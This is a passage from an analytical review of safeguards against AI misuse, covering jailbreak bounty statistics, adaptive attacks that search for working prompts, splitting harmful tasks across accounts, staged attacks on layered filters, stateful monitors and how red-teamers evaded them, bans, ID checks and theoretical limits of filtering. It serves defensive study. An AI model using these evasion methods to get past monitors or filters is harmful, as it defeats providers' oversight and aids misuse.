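| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
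| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues report the rates but not the intervals, which follow from the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of rare events is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

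P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

For the final system, k is 1. The upper end of the interval is 5.57, the value of λ at which the chance of one discovery or none is 2.5%. The lower end is 0.025, the value at which the chance of one or more discoveries is 2.5%. Dividing both by 198 gives the rates per thousand queries.

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, but the intervals overlap for most of their length. If the two systems were equally weak, and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among their 893,000 queries, the last system would have one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The improvement is plausible, especially because Anthropic designed the later systems to close known gaps, but these counts can't establish it. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the Poisson calculation assumes that discoveries are independent. One participant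 may send thousands of related queries and turn a single idea into several vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also changed the programme before it tested the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, which should have made good attacks easier to develop. It raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions, so some participants may have stopped pursuing partial successes that would still have counted as high-risk. It also stopped deducting queries from a limited supply of credits. If that led people to make more speculative attempts, the rate per query would fall even if the system were no harder to beat. Some of these changes could make the systems look weaker and others could make them look stronger, and nobody can easily separate their effects from those of the new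 classifiers.

Measuring an attacker's effort in hours avoids the problem of cheap queries, although it has problems of its own. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the participants' own accounts. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 of those hours to find and did not yield answers to all eight questions. Needing 30 hours would seriously hinder someone acting on impulse, but a determined person could do that much work in less than a week.

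The third system's result is the best reason for caution. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on it that answered all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort. The participants' failure therefore reflected who was trying and what resources they had, and the same might be true of the failure to find a successful attack on the final system.

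### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Human red-teaming at this scale is expensive, and many evaluations instead run a fixed list of attacks. In 2026, several researchers measured what such evaluations miss by comparing fixed or first attempts with attacks that adapt to the target. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how well Claude models refuse 7,826 harmful requests. Jain and colleagues tested models working as agents. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, tested language models as moderators of posts from Chinese online platforms.

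| Study | What it tests | Success of fixed or first attempts | Success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | Refusals by Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 0.04% to 0.17% | 5.0% to 8.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | Three models working as agents | 0% to 1.0% | 7.9% to 16.8% |
| Jian and colleagues | Seven models working as moderators (average) | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The percentages can't be compared across rows because the tasks and definitions of success differ so much. But within each row, the target looks much stronger on a fixed test than against an attacker who gets feedback.

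**Refusals.** Franco's fixed attacks disguised a request with codes or standard templates. In the adaptive attacks, a separate language model used the target model's replies to search for a wording that worked. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, agreed that the reply was harmful.

Part of the gap comes from the way Franco counted. A fixed attempt was a single message in one of six disguises, whereas an adaptive attempt could use many messages over three rounds. If we count requests instead, the six disguises together succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests on Opus 4.8, or about 1%. The adaptive search succeeded on 8.5%, so most of the difference remains.

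Franco also tried rewriting each request once to make it more persuasive, without using feedback. This worked on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5, 3% of those to Opus 4.8 and 7.63% of those to the newer Fable 5.1, close to the search's 8.75% on that model. Across both methods, the overall rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. An adversary with a plausible story may therefore need very few attempts. The newest model had the worst result, but Franco also used a newer attacking model against it, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

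Fable 5 did well under search partly because it returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to about 44% of attempts. When it did answer, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time, almost the same as the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Refusing to engage is a good defense against misuse, but it may also mean refusing more legitimate users, which Franco didn't measure.

These figures mainly describe the models' own refusals. Franco did not model the filters and account monitoring that surround a commercial product, although some of the empty replies may have come from filters on Anthropic's side. The requests ranged from trademark misuse to child exploitation, and the averages combine very different results. On cybersecurity requests, the search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5.

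In Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers tried to get an AI agent to reveal a secret or approve something it should have rejected. This is a somewhat different problem from a user asking for harmful help, and there were no separate detectors. But the experiments isolate the effect of repeated attempts well, because the researchers scored the same 945 recorded runs after one round and again after 15. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no failures in 315 runs each. By the fifteenth, attackers had succeeded in 25 runs against Opus and 30 against GPT-5.4, and the overall success rate was still rising when the experiment stopped.

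Franco found a different pattern. About half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded in the first of three rounds, probably because the easiest requests get through early and leave the harder ones. But three rounds are too few to show how many of the remaining requests a persistent attacker could eventually get through.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks without letting the attacker adapt them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against other models. A list of attacks collected from one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they had three times as many runs.

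Jian and colleagues started with 5,002 posts involving advertising, gambling, abuse, pornography or spam. A platform's moderation had missed all of them until users reported them, which helps explain why the tested moderators missed 38.4% before any further rewriting. A language model then developed a rewriting strategy for each of 229 groups of similar posts over 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator let it through and another model could still recognize the harmful intent.

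The rise to 80.3% overstates what ordinary users could do. The attacking model could read the moderator's reasons for each decision, which a platform would rarely reveal in such detail, and it refined each strategy on the same posts that determined the final score. The researchers also took 1,000 finished rewrites developed against each of three moderators and tried them on the other two, without further adjustment. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, which is a much smaller effect but still well above the 32% to 37% of original posts that these moderators missed.

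The result also depends heavily on the attacker. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the researchers' usual attacking model succeeded 73% of the time. Qwen3-32B, another open model, succeeded 39.9% of the time, barely more than the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without any rewriting. GPT-5.5 succeeded 12.3% of the time, mostly because it refused the task or produced harmless versions. An evaluator who used either Qwen3-32B or GPT-5.5 as the attacker could easily have concluded that the moderator was robust.

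Training on more ordinary examples didn't solve the problem. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small moderators on 5,000 labelled posts, and the attack success rate fell by three percentage points for one and rose slightly for the other two. They did not measure false positives, so a moderator that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

The 80.3% does not apply directly to classifiers that guard against weapons misuse, because the moderators were general-purpose models with short instructions and the disguised advertisements only had to make sense to human readers. A disguised request to a chatbot must also allow the model to give a good answer.

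### How much effort a successful attack takes

Almost any safeguard seems to fail eventually, so it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to break one. That varies enormously between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models with fixed attacks that combined known techniques, leaving out any method that adapts to the target. It tested the models as deployed, so the results can reflect filters as well as refusals. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

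| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal attacks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs the leaderboard, acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the costs are specific to this set of tools. The costs estimate how hard it is to find an attack, and attacks aren't necessarily for sale at those prices.

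The zeros are encouraging, but they don't rule out universal combinations. If 0.3% of random combinations were universal, a sample of 1,000 would still include none of them 5% of the time. With the same 0.3%, an adversary who tried 300 more would have a 59% chance of finding at least one, and adaptive attacks might do better.

Fable 5 had a serious failure shortly before this test. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Timm and colleagues' results date from mid-July, after Anthropic had addressed the problem. A fixed test can find a weakness like this only if it includes the right attack.

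The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to jailbreak a system in hours of expert work. Its 2025 report compared two leading systems released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, and more than seven hours to develop a new one for the later system. This is a real improvement, but it is based on only two systems and one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

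Protection in one area also doesn't imply protection in others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, contrasted the five hours of work needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse with the 10 minutes needed for other harmful content. More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better either. Across the models in a public competition, the institute found almost no correlation between scores on a science test and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

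The most recent figure is for hacking and comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reported in May that the red team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. This figure isn't directly comparable with the seven hours in the earlier report, because the system and the type of misuse were both different. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. This is less reassuring if experts can build their skill into software, and in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

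Adding layers of protection should increase the effort an adversary needs, but perhaps by less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a system has two layers, each of which lets through one attempt in 100. If the layers fail independently and an adversary has to beat both at once, one attempt in 10,000 will succeed. If the adversary can beat one layer first and reuse that solution while working on the next, success takes only about 200 attempts on average. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered system that reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks on a set of catastrophic requests to zero, and an attack in stages that succeeded 71% of the time. A provider can make staged attacks harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request, so that the adversary can't tell which layer they still have to beat.

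All of these estimates assume that the adversary can keep trying. Jain and colleagues' main experiment made this especially easy because the agent started each round with no memory of the previous ones. When the agent could remember earlier rounds, attackers succeeded in 17 of 54 runs on three tasks, down from 31 without memory. Attackers with instructions written for an agent with memory succeeded in only 8 of 54.

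## Can monitoring across requests and accounts catch what single messages hide?

A detector that judges one message at a time can't take earlier ones into account. If the fired technician rewords a request forty times, thirty-nine refusals don't make the fortieth any more likely. Still, every version contains the harmful request in some form, so a better detector could in principle catch them all.

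Splitting a task into parts is harder to deal with because each part may really be harmless. The technician might ask in one conversation how hospitals schedule their backups and in another how a remote-access program works. System administrators ask such questions every day, and the answers are dangerous only when combined. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better judgement of single requests can't solve this. Blocking the question may harm an honest user, and answering it may give an attacker a missing piece.

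*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets. The attackers divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

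### How a provider adds up evidence

Stateful monitoring detects misuse by adding up evidence over many requests, sessions or accounts. The provider has to store information about past requests, link related ones, combine their scores and decide when the total justifies an alarm.

*Living Off the LLM* (2025) recommends logging prompts, responses, user IDs, timestamps and session metadata. A provider could protect privacy better by storing only scores and short summaries, but then nobody could recheck the original text when a new kind of misuse was discovered. The simplest way to link requests is by account. To link requests from different accounts, a provider can compare their content or look for shared details such as timing.

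Averaging is a poor way to combine the scores. A user who sends one mildly suspicious message and a user who sends fifty have the same average, although the second is much more worrying. A running total takes persistence into account:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − c)

Here sₜ is the suspicion score of message t, and c is an allowance for ordinary messages. Suppose c is 0.2 and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1.5. Each message that scores 0.5 adds 0.3, so five in a row raise the alarm, even if a single-message detector would ignore anything below 0.8. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long innocent history doesn't delay the alarm if a user later turns to misuse.

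The time to detect is the number of harmful requests an adversary makes before the alarm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count it as zero if the monitor flags the first harmful request, and as the full length of the attack if the monitor never flags the attack. In the example above, the time to detect is four requests. If each message scored only 0.3, it would be 14.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a simple formula that adds up the highest risk in a conversation, how persistently risk appears and how many categories of risk are involved. On 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be attacks. The attacks in the test came from an existing collection, so nobody had adapted them to the formula.

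A running total of suspicion scores works only if the scores rise during an attack and stay low otherwise. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that, in an audit, a monitor that relied on this pattern caught 12% of successful attacks and flagged 15% of harmless conversations.

### Following one user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a test meant to contain questions that a weak model can't answer and a strong model refuses to answer. They used a language model to rewrite existing questions about hazardous subjects to make them more dangerous. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions where a safety-trained model refused to answer, weaker models were usually wrong, and capable models without such restrictions agreed on the answer.

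A small open model without safeguards then split each question into innocent-looking parts, put these to a stronger model and combined the answers. By itself, the small model did little better than guessing. With help from OpenAI's o3, which refused more than 90% of the questions when asked directly, it got 69% right. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it got 46%. The models are old and the test had only 50 multiple-choice questions, but the stronger models clearly contributed a lot without ever receiving a full question.

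The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of each raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

They then tried judging users instead of messages. For each user, the system kept a short list of the most suspicious messages so far and gave it to a classifier with each new message. On split questions, this raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the small trained classifier and from 0.71 to 0.86 for a much larger general model. A list of weak clues therefore seems most useful to a model that can reason about how they fit together.

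The method has trouble with users who send many messages. Suppose 1% of harmless messages look suspicious. A user with 400 harmless messages will have about four suspicious ones on the list, while most users with ten will have none. An adversary can also hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. This greatly increased false positives for every classifier the researchers tried.

### Raising the alarm at the right moment

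In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors for tasks that a user splits across messages in one conversation. These monitors are inexpensive language models that reread the conversation after each message and judge where the requests are leading. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reran them alongside other designs, testing 17 monitor configurations in total.

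The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. The main set of split tasks has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. A typical harmful task is divided into seven requests. Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside this window. The results below are for monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model, with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

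| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The user's requests so far, with Chen and colleagues' basic instructions | 94% | 14% |
| The overall intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 93% | 50% |

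Memory clearly helped the monitors recognize harmful transcripts, but even the best monitor flagged only half of them at the right time. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers read 21 of these flags and found that many were about preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that one came when nothing harmful had happened.

An early flag may be useful if it only prompts a closer look, but an automatic block at that stage could stop someone who has done nothing wrong. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, and the strict scoring counted this as early. After adjusting for this, its timing was about as good as that of the monitor that judged actions.

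Other features of the test make the monitors look better than they would in practice. The researchers chose the thresholds for timing on the same data they used for scoring, and choosing them on separate data lowered the Gemma results by about 12 percentage points on average. A 10% false positive rate is far too high for most real services. At that rate, if one conversation in a thousand were harmful and a monitor caught 95% of those, fewer than 1% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. The monitor with no memory still caught 78%, so these tasks were probably much less well disguised than the biology questions.

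The benchmark also includes transcripts in which the agent refuses as soon as the harmful request becomes clear. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. A provider deciding whether to ban the user might disagree, since the user did try to get the agent to do harm.

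### Linking requests from different accounts

None of this helps if the adversary uses a different account for each part of the task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that a weaker open model could solve none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them by dividing the work among copies of a stronger model, none of which was given the goal. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught about 20% of these attacks, compared with almost all attacks that split the task within one conversation.

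Their solution groups requests by meaning. For each request, a standard monitor gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster of requests, which is much faster than comparing it with every past request. The request joins the closest cluster if the match is good enough and otherwise starts a new one.

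The monitor stores the most suspicious requests in each cluster, whichever accounts they came from. When the sum of a cluster's highest suspicion scores passes a threshold, a language model reads the new request together with the stored ones and decides whether to refuse it. If the threshold is 2, for example, five requests that score 0.45 each would be enough, although none of them looks very suspicious alone. This slower check is rare, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

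The researchers hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. This is useful, but refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations would be a lot for a commercial service. The monitor's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

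Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to make related requests look unrelated, which delayed detection, and the researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing one tended to reuse similar versions of it even after switching accounts. Stateful monitoring can therefore help against rewording as well as splitting.

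Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that clustering similar queries does not by itself stop attackers who keep refining their attempts and adapt to the clustering.

### Why harmless users look alike too

Similarity between requests is weak evidence of misuse because harmless users also send similar requests. A class of students may all ask about the same assignment, and a company's software may send nearly identical text for thousands of customers. People also often reword a question when they get a bad answer or when a detector wrongly blocks it.

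The pattern of similarity between queries can sometimes help separate these cases. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for people trying to extract the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Their system links each query to the most similar earlier one and classifies the resulting network. It caught 91% to 100% of attacks and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries, including follow-up questions. But extracting hidden instructions is a much narrower goal than misuse in general, and the researchers excluded attackers who work together across accounts.

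Sun and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which harmless users ask for the same pieces of a task that an attacker needs. They built 91 hacking-related programming tasks that models refuse, split them into 365 pieces and collected 11,393 harmless requests for those pieces. The provider could use any account information it had but couldn't know whether answers sent to separate accounts would reach the same person.

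Their mathematical result is fairly simple when each attacker has one attempt and the provider can't distinguish an attacker's request from matching harmless ones. The lowest possible attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the number of harmless requests the provider is willing to block and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Suppose each of the 365 pieces has one matching harmless request. Blocking one piece of each task is enough to stop it, so D is 91, which is 25% of the harmless requests. If the provider will block only 1% of them, or 3.65 on average, attacks still succeed about 96% of the time.

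The provider does much better if harmless requests come from established accounts and the attacker's come from new ones. In the most favourable arrangement, a provider that treated new accounts with suspicion could stop all attacks limited to one attempt by blocking about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. But the attack success rate rose to 37% when attackers had two attempts and to 92% when they had sixteen.

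Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one based on the clustering monitor. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. On new types of task, every policy that stayed within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

This appears to contradict Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' results because the two tests used different harmless traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' ordinary traffic probably contained few requests for the same things the attacker wanted, so clusters of related requests stood out. Sun and colleagues made sure the clusters also contained harmless users. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between, and varies by subject. For instance, many people ask how to scan a network, but few ask about the rarer steps in making a weapon.

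### What a ban buys

A provider that can't recognize every harmful request can still limit how many attempts a person gets. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of triggering an immediate ban, and the user continues until one of these happens. The chance that the account succeeds first is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%

Without the ban, the same person would have a 63% chance of success after 100 tries. With the ban, they can still reach about 63% by using 50 accounts, because 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ is roughly 0.63. Their chances are higher if they learn from the accounts they lose.

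The ban is much less useful if it comes late. At 20 tries an hour, a one-day delay allows 480 more tries, and the chance of at least one success is about 99%.

| Delay between the trigger and the ban | Extra tries | Chance that one account succeeds | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | about 35 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 7% | 10 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 1 day | 480 | 99% | 1 |

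Bans therefore work only if the provider acts fast and new accounts are expensive. If bans are immediate, an adversary needs 51 accounts on average before one succeeds, which costs only $51 at $1 per account but $5,100 at $100 per account. If bans take a day, one account is nearly always enough, so even a price of $100 per account gives the provider little protection.

Actual delays vary a lot. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it determines that a user committed a bannable offence, but reaching that decision can take time. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a slower process for businesses that use GPT-5 and later models through its API. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. The delay is reasonable because a sudden cut-off would affect all of the business's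 customers. But an attacker making 20 tries an hour could make 3,360 in seven days, so the provider depends heavily on its other safeguards in the meantime.

Acting fast also leaves less time to check whether the user has done anything wrong. One solution is to start with a reversible measure, such as pausing an answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also describes temporary limits on access while the company reviews suspicious activity. These measures can keep an attacker from trying again for some hours, while a wrongly suspected user is delayed but keeps their account.

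### Making new identities costly

OpenAI warns businesses that blocking a user works only if the business also stops that person from opening a new account. OpenAI has had the same problem. Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, a user it had banned had a second account.

An email address costs almost nothing, so it is a poor basis for a ban. A phone number or payment card costs more, and a government ID is even harder to replace. Anthropic started asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that the company does not accept digital IDs or copies, and that an outside firm, Persona, holds the images. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that Anthropic can access the records when it needs them, such as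 for an appeal.

Identity checks should make it much harder for an ordinary person to return after a ban, but an organised group may have stolen identities or people willing to lend theirs. Everyone else has to trust a company with their face and identity documents, and a leak could do lasting damage because people can't replace their faces. Some people don't have a suitable ID. Others may avoid asking about an illness or an abusive partner if the question is tied to their name. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of users will have to complete a check.

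It seems more reasonable to require strong identification only for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does something like this for hacking by offering its most capable cyber models through a reviewed access programme, where approval applies to a particular person or organisation. This spares ordinary users the identity checks, but it doesn't stop someone from collecting harmless-looking pieces through ordinary accounts.

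### Remembering without reading

Detecting a pattern over time requires a record of earlier activity, which conflicts with zero data retention contracts. Under these contracts, the provider doesn't keep a business's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

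Anthropic first addressed this problem by introducing a 30-day data retention policy for business customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. Thirty days is long enough to reveal many split tasks, but Anthropic expects some novices to need months to develop a weapon, and their earliest requests would be deleted by then. Anthropic has since softened the policy. It plans to let businesses keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 without retention.

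OpenAI began introducing its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity. The customer can then investigate the alert and share details with OpenAI to appeal a decision, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*.

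In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says Anthropic and OpenAI differ over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep only the alert. OpenAI's approach could work well when a hospital wants to find one dishonest employee. It is much weaker when the customer is the adversary, because the customer can then decide what evidence to share.

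### Other providers and open models

A banned user can also move to another provider. Providers could make this harder by telling each other which accounts they have banned, and some of the technology for this already exists. A business can identify each end user to OpenAI with a scrambled (hashed) version of their email address. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes such identifiers to several providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If two providers received the same identifier, they could in principle recognize the same user without exchanging conversations.

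People could easily avoid such matching by using a new email address, so it would need to rely on an identity that is harder to replace. Hashing also offers limited privacy, because anyone with a list of email addresses can scramble them the same way and look for matches. Sharing bans also makes mistakes more serious, because someone whom one company wrongly bans might lose access to every major model, with no obvious place to appeal. Sharing a warning that prompts each company to look at its own evidence would be safer than sharing the ban itself.

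Monitoring across accounts does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. If one of these is good enough for an adversary's purpose, banning their account mostly moves the misuse to where nobody can detect it. The benefit of a ban depends on how much more the provider's model can do than the best open one, which varies by task. A ban probably achieves very little against someone writing spam, but it could matter a great deal against someone who needs help with a difficult biology problem.

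But an adversary can combine the two. In both experiments where a weaker model split up the task, the combination succeeded far more often than the weaker model alone. The strong model's provider would have logged only the innocent-looking parts, because the plan and the final answer stayed with the model the adversary controlled.

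## Is there a limit to what any filter can catch?

A filter that fails a test may only need better engineering, but some theorists argue that no filter could catch everything, however well a provider built it. What their proofs mean in practice depends on their assumptions and on whether each claim holds for every model and filter or only for some.

### Deciding what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a rule that lets a text through if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with something harmless, such as a refusal. Checking whether a text belongs to P is easy if P depends only on wording, such as the absence of certain slurs. Providers mostly care about meaning, which is much harder to check.

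To judge a computer program by its meaning, a filter must determine what the program does. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class includes all behaviours or none. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would erase a hospital's database. For any program Q, one could write a second program that simulates Q and erases the database if Q finishes. Running the filter on the second program would then show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no such filter can exist.

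Every filter must therefore misclassify at least one program. A filter can still stop every harmful program by blocking everything it can't verify as harmless, but it will then block some harmless programs too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limited input. Virus scanners are useful despite facing the same theoretical problem.

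Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any code the user describes, that the user may be able to decode it, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Suppose a model has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden at first. A user might have a code in which A stands for D, so A must be forbidden too, and B and C must be forbidden for the same reason. In general, either every text is forbidden or none is.

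This proof is less damaging than it sounds, because it depends on forbidding any answer that some user might be able to decode into something harmful. By that standard, a provider would have to forbid even "good morning", since some user might have a code that gives it a harmful meaning. A provider needs to know how likely a hidden meaning is, and the user's instructions to the model are good evidence of that. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover filters that check the input and output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

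### Permitted pieces and a forbidden whole

Their composition argument applies to every kind of filter, including simple word lists. A forbidden text w can often be written as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each piece e is permitted and S is the structure that joins them. A user who already knows S can ask for the pieces in separate conversations, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time never receives S. Glukhov and colleagues take this to an extreme. In principle, a model that could give only two different answers could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time.

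The argument also reveals little about how much effort splitting takes. In the extreme case, a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 exchanges, which a provider would almost certainly notice. Larger pieces need fewer exchanges, but the user has to know what to ask for. Someone who requests a text letter by letter must already know the text and so learns nothing. Splitting is most useful to someone who understands how the parts fit together but can't produce them. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk has to be assessed case by case.

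A provider could rule out dangerous combinations by allowing only a fixed list of approved inputs and outputs and checking every combination in advance. But even 1,000 approved answers can form about 166 million sets of three, and the fixed list would also make the model little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring across requests recovers some of the missing context, but it works less well when harmless users ask for the same pieces.

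### When the filter is weaker than the model

Providers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that if certain cryptography is secure, this difference in compute can allow misuse that no such filter can catch.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and asks for the remainder when a very large power is divided by n:

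r^(2^t) mod n

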